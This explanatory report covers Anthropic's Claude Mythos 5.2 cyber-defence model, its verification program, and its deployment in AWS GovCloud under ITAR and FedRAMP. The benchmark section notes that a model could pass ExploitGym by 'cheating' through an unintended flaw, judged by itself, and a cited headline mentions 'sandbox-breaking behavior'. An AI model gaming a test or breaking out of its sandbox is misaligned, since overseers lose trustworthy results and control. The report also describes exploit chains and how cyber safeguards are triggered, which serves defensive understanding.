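# Claude Mythos 5.2 for verified US public sector cyber defenders

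## What did Anthropic offer US public sector security teams in November 2026?

Claude Mythos is a restricted line of AI models that the US company Anthropic builds for advanced cybersecurity work, chiefly finding software weaknesses and helping to fix them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic opened the newest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to US public sector security teams. Once Anthropic has verified who they are, the teams can use the model through Amazon's government cloud.

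Anthropic's offer, set out in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026), covers Mythos 5.2 and two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Teams use the models through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that provides models from several developers. For this offer, Bedrock runs in AWS GovCloud (US), a set of cloud regions that AWS keeps separate for government bodies and regulated organisations. The owner or administrator of an organisation's account applies on behalf of its security team through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP). The program checks security professionals and relaxes some of Anthropic's restrictions for those it approves, at one of three access tiers.

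Anthropic says Mythos had never before been available in GovCloud. It also says GovCloud is the first region where approved customers may use Mythos on work subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on who may receive defence-related technical data.

At least one news outlet overstated the second of these. The headline of 商傳媒's *Anthropic資安AI登陸AWS政府雲 首度支援美軍規機密工作* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes Mythos as supporting classified work to US military standards. But ITAR is an export control, so permission to use Mythos on ITAR data does not extend to classified information. Drawings for a military radar part, for example, can be unclassified, and the company that holds them still may not pass them to a foreign person without authorisation. Classification is a separate system, in which officials mark information by the harm its disclosure would do and readers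 need a clearance.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the flaw. A patch is a change that removes the flaw.

Suppose a benefits website shows a claimant's file at a web address that ends in the claim number, and the site never checks whether the claim belongs to the logged-in user. The missing check is the vulnerability. The exploit is a short script that tries every possible number and saves each file, and the patch is a few lines of code that add the check.

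Defenders write exploits to find out which flaws are real threats. A flaw that looks alarming in the source code may turn out to be unreachable in the running system, and trying to exploit it is the surest way to tell. A team with hundreds of suspected flaws needs this kind of proof to decide what to repair first. But intruders want working exploits too, which makes the ability to write them "dual use". Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason for blocking most cyber work on the models that anyone can buy. When Anthropic unveiled the first Mythos model in April, it raised fears that AI could break into software before the owners had secured it, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

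### How Mythos relates to Fable, Opus and Sonnet

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic sells it to everybody. Mythos goes to organisations that have passed a check. A verified agency that moves from Fable 5.2 to Mythos 5.2 therefore gets a model that will do more of the security work it is asked to do, but is no more capable.

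Opus and Sonnet are separate, cheaper model families. On Anthropic's general price list, Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and $40 per million output tokens. At Sonnet 5.5's release, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that it costs $2 and $10, and that Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Sonnet. Because Mythos costs four times as much per token as Sonnet, an agency with millions of lines of old code to read has a good reason to give some of the work to the smaller models.

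The cheaper models are also capable at this work. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5's cyber abilities as comparable to those of Opus 5, an earlier and more expensive model. In October, Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as its "most capable cyber model yet" on the programme's help page, which also listed Mythos 5.1. By the end of November, Anthropic ranked Mythos first instead, claiming that version 5.2 catches more vulnerabilities than the company's previous models and is better at reproducing and fixing them.

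### What the cyber safeguards do

The cyber safeguards are automated classifiers that check requests to a model and its answers, and block those that look like high-risk or prohibited cyber activity. According to the October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, any user may still use the ordinary models to review code for security, model threats, patch known problems, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort security alerts. Analysing malware or confirming that an exploit works may set off the classifiers.

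In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German security blogger Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes running into the safeguards on 26 September. He was working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when Opus 5.5 stopped mid-answer. According to a notice, the safeguards had flagged the session under the label "cyber", and the older Opus 4.8 was answering instead. Van de Meer writes that he had not been planning anything offensive, and that he had also been blocked several times while tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. He thinks the likely explanation is that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

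Sonnet 5.5 behaves similarly. It is the first Sonnet with such restrictions, Constantin reported, and it passes higher-risk cyber requests to Sonnet 5. This is a problem for a government team that wants to test its own systems, since a classifier will mistake many of its requests for an intruder's.

Verification changes this only in part. Van de Meer separates two categories in Anthropic's rules:

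- Prohibited uses have almost no defensive purpose. His examples are writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. Anthropic blocks these for everyone, verified or not.
- High-risk dual use covers work with a legitimate defensive purpose, such as exploiting a flaw during an authorised test or building offensive security tools. Anthropic blocks this by default, and the CVP can open it.

Approved teams may still have permitted work blocked while Anthropic refines its classifiers, according to the newer version of its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay the same.

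### What was new on 30 November

Less of the offer was new than the announcement might suggest to someone reading it cold. The main releases of 2026 ran as follows:

- 7 April: Mythos Preview, the first of the line. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported its limited release, under a programme called Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any customer could use Fable 5, according to AWS (2026), while Mythos 5 went to the small group that already had Mythos Preview.
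- 1 September: Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, as AWS (2026) announced.
- 22 September: Opus 5.5 in GovCloud.
- 28 September: Sonnet 5.5, in GovCloud on the day of its release.
- 6 October: the expanded CVP, into which Anthropic merged Glasswing. Its members could use Mythos 5.1.
- 9 November: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- 30 November: Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud.

The two GovCloud dates for Opus and Sonnet are second-hand. The Korean reporter 송 (2026), in *AWS GovCloud서 클로드 코드 쓴다…오푸스·소넷 5.5로 ITAR 업무 길 열려*, took them from a summary of AWS's notices on the technology site Unite.AI. The order of events is in little doubt, though, because on 5 October AWS published a guide to running Claude Code on both models in GovCloud for organisations with ITAR obligations. ITAR use was therefore new only for Mythos, since agencies and contractors could already use Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for such work eight weeks earlier.

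GovCloud customers already had a version of the Mythos model. Fable 5.1, which is the Mythos model with added safeguards, had been available in the region since the start of September. At the end of November, customers gained access to a newer version without some of those safeguards, three weeks after that version's general launch.

They also gained a way to loosen the safeguards on the models they already had. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞* (2026), reported that the CVP now covers the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 already in the region, and that Anthropic adjusts their cyber safeguards once a team passes verification. In late September, van de Meer had found that the programme was not available on Bedrock. For an agency that had spent the autumn running into Opus 5.5's classifiers, this change may well matter more day to day than the arrival of Mythos.

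It is harder to tell how many agencies can take up the offer at once. Besides verification, 凤凰网 mentions "other eligibility conditions" without listing them. One may be the requirement on Anthropic's help page that organisations using the programme on Bedrock have an exemption from its data retention rules. Under those rules, Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers for a time to detect misuse. Anthropic says the limit exists because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. The page has no separate entry for GovCloud, so it is unclear whether a federal or state team there needs the same exemption.

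### Why Anthropic says government needs it

Anthropic argues that a successful attack on an agency could interrupt benefit payments, emergency response or public health work, and that the people who depend on these services usually have no other provider. In October, Anthropic (2026) had already made government systems a priority of its Cyber Mission, a long-term programme of tools and research for defenders.

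Anthropic argues that agencies that check their code one service at a time can miss serious vulnerabilities that arise from how the services connect. An attacker can use several individually minor weaknesses one after another, in an exploit chain, to read sensitive records, take control of a system or shut it down. This is a reasonable account of why large, interconnected government systems are hard to secure and why agencies would want such a model. But it would apply just as well to a bank or a hospital group, so it doesn't explain why agencies need a separate route to the model.

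Alex Martinez, AWS's director of global government solutions architecture, explained the reason for the separate route in the announcement, saying that government security teams wanted frontier AI for cyber defence "without giving up the controls their missions require". He described GovCloud as infrastructure built for ITAR work and "operated by U.S. citizens". An agency whose code or data falls under such rules cannot simply send it to an ordinary commercial service. Martinez, whose company runs GovCloud, also predicted that verified defenders would find and fix vulnerabilities faster, but he gave no measurements to support this.

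Brad Medairy, who heads the national cybersecurity business of the contractor Booz Allen, wants the government to use these models to harden its systems before threats evolve further. He also thinks US models lead the world in finding vulnerabilities. His firm took part in the earlier limited-access programme, so he speaks from experience of the product but is not a disinterested party.

Anthropic acknowledges that finding flaws is only part of the job. Organisations in the earlier programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but the company wrote in October that it had not achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It now sees checking the findings as the bottleneck, according to 凤凰网's summary of the announcement. Mythos can find a vulnerability and draft a fix, but security staff still have to interpret the result, judge the risk and approve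 the change. Anthropic advises IT leaders to add people for checking and repair as discovery speeds up. An agency already short of such people could, a few weeks after approval, have a much longer list of known flaws and nobody free to work through it.

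## How do the models find and fix hidden vulnerabilities?

A security team gives the model a codebase. The model reads it for possible flaws, tests each one on a copy of the software and writes up those it confirms. It can do most of this without help, but people have to set the limits of the search beforehand and decide afterwards what to change.

Radare2, an open-source toolkit for analysing compiled programs, went through such a search in October 2026. It has more than a million lines of code, and one person, pancake, maintains it as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how the maintainer applied to a scanning service that Anthropic had just opened to open-source projects for free. Two weeks later, pancake received 372 reports by email. They explained the flaws and how to reproduce them, and included crash logs and the inputs that trigger the failures. The maintainer could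 test every report and spotted no false positives. Radare2 had already been through a round of fixes for bugs that an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year.

### From source code to a tested patch

Take a program that accepts scanned forms, where every file begins with a number stating how many pages follow. A model looking for flaws in it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the code, looking for places where data arrives from outside, and traces where that data goes.
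2. It forms a hypothesis. Perhaps the program reserves memory for the stated number of pages and never checks that the number is right.
3. It builds a copy of the program in an isolated environment, cut off from the live service and its data, and runs the copy on a file with a wrong page number.
4. If the copy fails, the model makes it fail again and saves the file and the steps, so that somebody else can get the same result. If nothing goes wrong, the model revises the hypothesis or drops it.
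5. It judges severity. Can a stranger send such a file, and would that merely crash the program or give the stranger control of the server?
6. It drafts a patch, in this case a check on the page number.
7. It runs the bad file on the patched copy, then runs the program's ordinary tests to see whether the patch broke anything.

The radare2 maintainer gives much of the credit for the reports to Anthropic's private "harness", the software around the model that builds and tests the code. The harness compiled radare2 with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, then ran it, produced the triggering inputs and verified the findings. An agency that calls Mythos through Bedrock gets the model but may not get this harness. If it has to build its own, the quality of its reports will depend partly on how good that harness is.

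Once the model has the code and a safe place to run it, it can do the reading and testing alone. Someone still has to authorise the test and make sure the test environment is isolated. People also need to help judge how severe a flaw is. The model can work out from the code that a malicious file gives an attacker control of the server, but the code usually doesn't show that the agency switched off the upload page last year, or that the server also holds tax records.

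Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, the company's product for scanning codebases. The product returns each finding with a suggested fix, ratings for confidence and severity, and a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of flaw types. A person must review and approve every patch before anyone can apply it. A team that calls the model directly has to set up this approval step itself.

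The security company Endor Labs gave coding tasks to Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, and scored separately whether the code worked and whether it was secure. Endor Labs reports in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* that the model passed on function far more often than on security, and that its security score was no better than Fable 5.1's. Endor Labs sells tools for securing code, so the result suits its business. The scores also don't translate directly into an error rate for Mythos's patches, because a model that has just reproduced a flaw can use that reproduction to test its fix. But that test covers only the failure the model reproduced, so a patch can pass it and still leave a similar flaw a few lines further down.

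Human review takes time. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them.

### Flaws that cause no crash

In the scanned-forms example, the crash confirms the model's hypothesis. Many flaws give no such signal. The benefits website in the previous section shows any claimant's file to any logged-in user, and it never crashes. The page loads quickly and without errors, even when the user shouldn't have access to the file.

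A logic bug makes software break a rule, often an unwritten one, about how it should behave, such as "claimants see only their own files". Automated tools struggle to find logic bugs because they need an "oracle", a general test that separates a bug from normal behaviour. A crash is a good oracle for memory errors, but logic bugs have no equivalent.

A language model can sometimes infer the missing rule from a program's code, comments and purpose, and then look for places that break it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests of four ways of using language models for this, both on past logic bugs and in a search for unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best, which is encouraging for a government team because it is unlikely to have researchers to spare for building a more elaborate one.

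Logic bugs probably matter more to public sector defenders than memory errors do. Much of the software behind public services controls who can see or change a record, and its worst failures are giving or refusing that access wrongly. Logic bugs are also harder to confirm. When a model reports that a caseworker can see files from another district, only someone who knows the agency's rules can tell whether that access is a flaw or intended.

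### Weaknesses that arise between systems

A logic bug can also span two systems, and a reviewer who checks one system at a time will probably miss it. For example, the public might use a benefits portal, while a separate records service holds the case files. Only the portal can contact the records service.

The portal lets claimants enter a family member's case number so they don't have to retype shared details such as an address. It accepts any number without checking it. A reviewer would notice the missing check but might well rate it as minor, since the portal itself stores only the number.

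When the portal sends a case number, the records service returns the whole file without checking whether the claimant may see it. A reviewer of the records service might rate this as minor too, because no outsider can reach the service and the portal presumably checks who is asking.

Together, the two weaknesses let anyone with an account read anyone's file, including medical and bank details. Each reviewer described their own system accurately but was wrong about the other one, which they had not been asked to look at.

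To find this flaw, a model needs the code of both services and has to follow the case number from the web form to the files. Confirming it requires a test environment that runs both services with invented claimants. The best repair is a permission check in the records service, which would also protect the files from any other program that connects later. A check in the portal is also worth adding. If different contractors built the two services, getting all the code may be harder than analyzing it.

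AI models reduce the work of reviewing many systems together. Anthropic cites an analyst at Booz Allen who used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in twelve days. According to the firm, a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. These figures show how much code the analyst covered, but not how many of the flaws, if any, came from connections between the systems.

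There is better evidence that models can link weaknesses once they have found them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The model had to get through a company network in stages, each opening the way to the next. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts, gentic.news reported, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded in two of ten. On another range, which imitated an industrial control system, both models got stuck in the ordinary office IT, not in the control system itself, according to The Decoder.

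Those results are from the first Mythos model, and newer models can do more. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Most required several steps and little or no action by the victim. Anthropic found them with an unreleased research model, so Mythos 5.2 may not find the same ones.

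### A flaw that lasted 27 years

One of the first Mythos Preview findings that Anthropic publicised was a flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security. The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* noted in April that the flaw had been there for 27 years, and also mentioned a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. To find the OpenBSD flaw, Anthropic's researchers put the source code in an isolated container and gave the model little more than an instruction to look for a vulnerability. OpenBSD's developers have since patched it.

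The OpenBSD flaw's age is impressive because the system's developers audit their code and outsiders have long been able to read it. Still, a flaw can survive for decades because it is subtle or because nobody looked closely at those lines, and we can't tell which from its age alone. Its age does suggest that old government software, which far fewer people have read, contains flaws that are similarly old.

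Another early find that Anthropic publicised was a flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. A brief by the security site flyingpenguin (2026) argues that the model recalled this flaw instead of discovering it. According to the brief, programmers had fixed the error in 2007 in code that FreeBSD shares with other projects, and that fix was in the model's training data, but nobody had applied it to FreeBSD. It also says that all eight open-weight models tested, which anyone can download, could detect the flaw.

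The fix was available to learn from, but that doesn't prove the model relied on it. Whether it did hardly matters to somebody running FreeBSD, since the machine was vulnerable either way and a model that remembers forgotten fixes is useful. But a state's custom-built benefits system has no public history of fixes for a model to remember. Recall is therefore the main worry about the test scores as well for agencies with a lot of in-house code.

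### What the tests measure

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the evidence for the Mythos models is much better on exploiting.

At the launch of Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks over its previous best model, Opus 4.6. On *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2025), the score rose from 67% to 83%. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks from real open-source projects. In each, the model gets a general description of a known vulnerability and one attempt to reproduce it. This is a fair test of reproducing vulnerabilities but a weak test of finding them, because the description tells the model roughly what to look for.

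The research group Epoch AI looked at the same model and concluded that it was much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses, but was unsure how much better it was at finding them. This was because every benchmark for finding flaws in source code was "saturated", meaning that the best models already scored too high for the results to separate them.

By September, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym for the same reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 uses four other tests, all run with the safeguards switched off. Two of them clearly show the difference between the skills.

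The first test draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously feeds odd inputs to widely used open-source software to see what breaks. Anthropic selected about 830 entry points from 228 projects. The model gets one entry point and no hint about what is wrong. It gets partial credit for causing a memory error and full credit for taking control of which instructions the program runs next.

The other test uses Firefox 147, an old version of the browser whose flaws Mozilla has since patched. The model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 found, sorted into 50 categories, and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. It gets five attempts per category.

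| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: trials with at least a memory error | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full marks | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The three models find memory errors about equally often, but Mythos 5.1 is far better than Opus 5 at turning them into exploits. Anthropic chose entry points where it already knew that some input causes a crash, so the finding rate may not hold for an agency's code, which may contain no such errors. The Firefox test runs without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines a hijacked web page, so the result of 245 out of 250 doesn't mean that the model can break into a real copy of Firefox almost every time.

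The remaining tests also measure exploitation:

- ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 marks for progress from a first crash to full control. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 marks in a single uninterrupted attempt. It averaged 12.6 when the test software told it to keep trying each time it gave up early. Across both versions it reached full control in 222 of 410 runs.
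- ExploitGym has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 here. A model could cheat by getting in through some other flaw, so a judge checks each success, but the judge is the same model that is taking the test.

For a defender, these scores are most relevant to the middle of the procedure, where the model has to prove that a flaw is real and show how serious it could be. Many of the flaws tested are memory errors, so the scores are better evidence about browsers and operating systems than about a benefits portal that shows the wrong person's file.

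### What is new in Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November, it reported results from CVE Rediscovery, a test of how well models find vulnerabilities. The test covers 1,829 published vulnerabilities, which are identified by standard CVE numbers. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mythos therefore missed about 190 and Opus about 340. The misses are probably the more useful comparison for a defender, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw.

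However, recall could inflate both scores, because the flaws are public and either model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them or their fixes. Endor Labs had to discard 63 solutions from Fable 5.2, the newest model, because it had recalled the original project's fix. If both models recall a similar share of the flaws, the gap between their scores is still some evidence of a difference in skill, but 89.6% would be too high a forecast for code that isn't in any model's training data.

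The reports from users avoid this problem because they concern flaws that nobody had published. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics" of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Both reports became public through Anthropic's launch, and companies choose their most satisfied customers for launches. Still, Mozilla had worked with successive Claude models all year, so it was well placed to compare them. If its experience is typical, Mythos 5.2 is a real advance in finding flaws, which the September tests had not shown for Mythos 5.1.

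The CVE Rediscovery score doesn't show whether 5.2 is also better at fixing flaws, as Anthropic claims, because a model can find a flaw and still write a poor patch for it. An agency would benefit from counting how many draft patches its reviewers accept unchanged.

### How the three models compare

Anthropic ranked Opus 5.5 first in October and Mythos first in November because it released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In October the newest Mythos was version 5.1, which Opus 5.5 had matched or beaten on every cyber evaluation in the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026), published by Anthropic on 22 September. Mythos 5.2 then overtook Opus 5.5 on CVE Rediscovery. The lead could change again with the next Opus, so a team approved for both lines shouldn't assume that Mythos is always the stronger model.

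In July, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at spotting flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic said the exploitation gap was deliberate and that it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, SecurityWeek reported. It attributed Opus 5's cyber skill to general improvement. This helps explain why cheaper models can be good at finding flaws, since much of that work is careful reading of code, which any strong programming model can do. Two months later, Opus 5.5 had closed the gap in exploitation as well.

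On CVE Rediscovery, Opus 5.5 found about nine flaws for every ten that Mythos 5.2 found, at half the price per token. The difference in total cost also depends on how many tokens each model uses, which the score doesn't measure. Opus looks like the better value for a first pass over a large codebase. Mythos makes more sense for systems where one missed flaw would be disastrous, and for rechecking code that Opus has already searched.

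Sonnet 5.5 is harder to assess because the best guide is Anthropic's comparison of it with Opus 5. If that comparison holds across different kinds of work, Sonnet should find memory errors about as often as Mythos 5.1 did, at a quarter of Mythos 5.2's price per token, but should fail much more often at proving that a flaw is exploitable. A team that used only Sonnet could end up with a long list of plausible findings and little help in deciding which to fix first. The team could instead have Sonnet read the code first and pass the suspicious parts to Mythos for testing.

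## What does running the models in AWS GovCloud change?

AWS GovCloud (US) has two cloud regions, one in the western United States and one in the eastern. A region is a group of data centres that customers use as a single location. AWS launched GovCloud in 2011 and added the second region in 2018, according to AWS (2026). US citizens working on US soil operate both. The US Navy, one of the larger customers, uses GovCloud to run a system that tracks roughly $70 billion in parts and goods and has 72,000 users by AWS's count.

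Private companies with regulated data can also use GovCloud, but AWS requires the main account holder to be a US citizen or permanent resident. AWS's own operators must be US citizens, but customers decide which of their employees can log in. A contractor can therefore still break export law inside GovCloud by giving a foreign colleague a password.

Running Mythos in AWS GovCloud affects who could see the code an agency submits and which rules allow the agency to submit it. It does not make the model better at finding flaws.

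### What ITAR asks of anyone who holds defence data

ITAR covers technical data and software for the military items on a State Department list. Technical data is the information needed to design, build, operate, repair or modify those items. Exporting either requires authorisation, and showing a controlled drawing to a foreign person counts as exporting even inside the United States.

A contractor that uses a model in an ordinary cloud region to check a military radar's source code may not know the nationality of the administrators who could reach the servers, or exactly where the servers are. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, customers in ordinary regions could use Sonnet 5.5 in early November only if they let AWS route their requests between regions, either within a geography such as the United States or worldwide. GovCloud's western region was the only one that could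 process a Sonnet 5.5 request without involving another region, and GovCloud customers had no worldwide routing option.

Since 2020, ITAR has let companies keep unclassified technical data on ordinary clouds if they encrypt it end to end and give nobody else the means to decrypt it. That works for storing backups, but not for finding flaws in code, because the model has to read the code unencrypted.

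ITAR does not ban ordinary clouds outright, and a contractor could in principle find another provider that gives only US persons access to the data. Using GovCloud avoids that search. For Claude, Anthropic tells public sector customers that they can process ITAR data only through Bedrock.

### ITAR, FedRAMP, impact levels and classification

A cloud that meets the ITAR rules for weapons data may still be unfit for less sensitive data, because ITAR is one of four separate sets of rules and meeting one doesn't mean meeting the others.

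**ITAR** makes whoever holds the data responsible for compliance, so customers remain responsible for using GovCloud lawfully. No government office certifies a cloud as ITAR-compliant. When AWS calls GovCloud suitable for ITAR work, it is describing how it built and staffs the regions.

**FedRAMP** is the US government's programme for assessing and authorising the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Its traditional levels are Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach could do. FedRAMP is now moving to lettered classes. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) describes Class C as closest to the old Moderate level. AWS now writes "Class D" where it used to write "High".

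**Impact levels** are the Defense Department's own scale for cloud services. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive enough for the law to protect. Level 5 is for the more sensitive of this information and for unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified as Secret.

The November offer of Mythos 5.2 covers only GovCloud, and classified work runs in different clouds. AWS has regions for Secret and Top Secret data, and Mitchell (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors* that in July it opened a new one, Secret-West, to defence contractors with clearances. Anthropic tells customers that Claude is available in the Secret region, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced an older model for Top Secret work.

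The radar code could fall under several of these rules. It is ITAR data no matter who holds it, and if the contractor handles it for the Pentagon, it may also be controlled information that belongs at level 4 or 5. A state's unemployment benefits system may fall under none of them, since FedRAMP applies to federal agencies and the state has no ITAR data.

### Which approvals cover the three models

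AWS says GovCloud meets the requirements of FedRAMP Class D, impact levels 4 and 5, and ITAR. But a model can be available in GovCloud before it has any authorisation, so AWS tells customers to check which models are authorised at each level.

For example, AWS made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 available in GovCloud's western region on 3 June (AWS, 2026). Approval for FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 followed on 25 June, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). During those three weeks, a federal agency could have enabled the model before it was approved.

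AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* lists the FedRAMP status of each model in a table. In the version of 8 May 2026, the newest Claude models were from the 4.5 family. Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did not exist yet, and there has been no public announcement since then that any of them has FedRAMP High or impact-level approval. AWS may have updated the table without an announcement, so an agency should check the current version before it sends any data.

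| Rules | What they control | Status of the three models in GovCloud |
|---|---|---|
| ITAR | Who may receive defence-related technical data | On offer for ITAR work |
| FedRAMP High (Class D) | Which cloud services may handle federal data whose loss would do severe harm | No public confirmation |
| Impact levels 4 and 5 | Which cloud services may handle sensitive unclassified defence data | No public confirmation |
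| Classification | Who may read classified information, and on which systems | Not covered |

Anthropic argues that the models need no authorisation of their own, because FedRAMP and the impact levels certify cloud services and a model is just a software component that runs inside one. On that reading, Mythos 5.2 is covered as soon as Bedrock in GovCloud offers it. The argument is coherent, but it fits badly with AWS's practice of announcing approvals model by model and even listing two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately. The official who must approve an agency's use of Mythos will probably want to see it on AWS's list of approved models.

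商傳媒 reported, based on an article on the website Wisevoter, that Fable 5.1 already has FedRAMP High approval. AWS didn't mention any such approval when it released Fable 5.1 in GovCloud. Even if the report is right, it doesn't establish whether Mythos 5.2, a newer version, is approved.

An approval may be missing only because the paperwork takes longer than the release, so its absence doesn't show that the models failed an assessment. But a probable future approval doesn't justify a federal agency sending sensitive data today.

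### How long GovCloud customers have waited for new models

The first Claude approvals took much longer. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), that model and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku received FedRAMP High and DoD Impact Level 4 and 5 approval in GovCloud eleven months later.

Availability has sped up a great deal since then:

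| Model | General release | Available in GovCloud | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | Six weeks |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | About three weeks |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | First half of August 2026 | One to three weeks |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | None |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | None |
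| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | None |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 (restricted) | 30 November 2026 | Three weeks |

In early November, AWS's regional list had no GovCloud entry for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5.1. The three-week delay for Mythos 5.2 was long by the standard of September, but GovCloud customers had been unable to get previous Mythos versions at all. Neither company has explained the delay, though setting up verification for GovCloud accounts may have caused it.

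### Which data may leave GovCloud

AWS publishes a list, for each service, of the data that may leave GovCloud in normal operation. Anything not on the list stays. For Bedrock the list is short. According to AWS, two kinds of customer-defined metadata may leave, and only when the customer asks AWS to investigate a reported problem:

- metadata about custom models, which a customer has adapted for its own use
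- metadata about reserved capacity that the customer rents without a long commitment

Prompts and answers are not on the list, so an agency that sends its source code to Mythos in GovCloud can expect the code to stay there during ordinary processing.

AWS also warns customers not to put export-controlled data into the settings of a Bedrock model evaluation, including resource tags and the names of storage folders. An engineer could easily make this mistake by naming a folder after the radar component whose code it holds and including the component's operating frequency, because the name alone could contain technical data.

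Data could also end up in the wrong place while a model is being set up. Every GovCloud account has a linked account in AWS's ordinary cloud, where the customer must accept a model's licence before switching the model on in GovCloud. One of the two ways to accept it is to run a prompt in a chat window in the ordinary account. A harmless greeting is enough, but an administrator who tries out the model on a real file would send that file to a region outside GovCloud.

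Requests may also travel between the two GovCloud regions. AWS used this kind of routing when it released Sonnet 4.5 there in 2025. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 can run entirely in the western region, but only through bedrock-mantle, a newer endpoint (the address to which software sends requests). Mythos 5.2 is not available through that endpoint, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. It runs on the older one, where AWS offered the other Claude models in GovCloud only with routing between regions. If Mythos works the same way, an agency can't choose which region processes its code. That makes no difference under ITAR but would matter to an agency whose own rules require a single location.

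### What happens to the prompts afterwards

Nobody at AWS or Anthropic can see the prompt or the answer during inference, while the model is processing a request. AWS calls this "zero operator access". It doesn't cover what happens to the text after the model returns its answer.

For most Claude models on Bedrock, neither AWS nor Anthropic keeps prompts or outputs. AWS (2026) launched Opus 5 in July with this zero data retention (ZDR) as the default. Anthropic has stricter rules for Mythos and Fable. Starting with Fable 5, it has required customers to accept 30 days of data retention, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. An intruder with two stolen passwords might ask about a login page from one account and, a few days later, about the database behind it from the other. Each request looks like a routine security test, and only somebody who can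 compare them could notice the attack.

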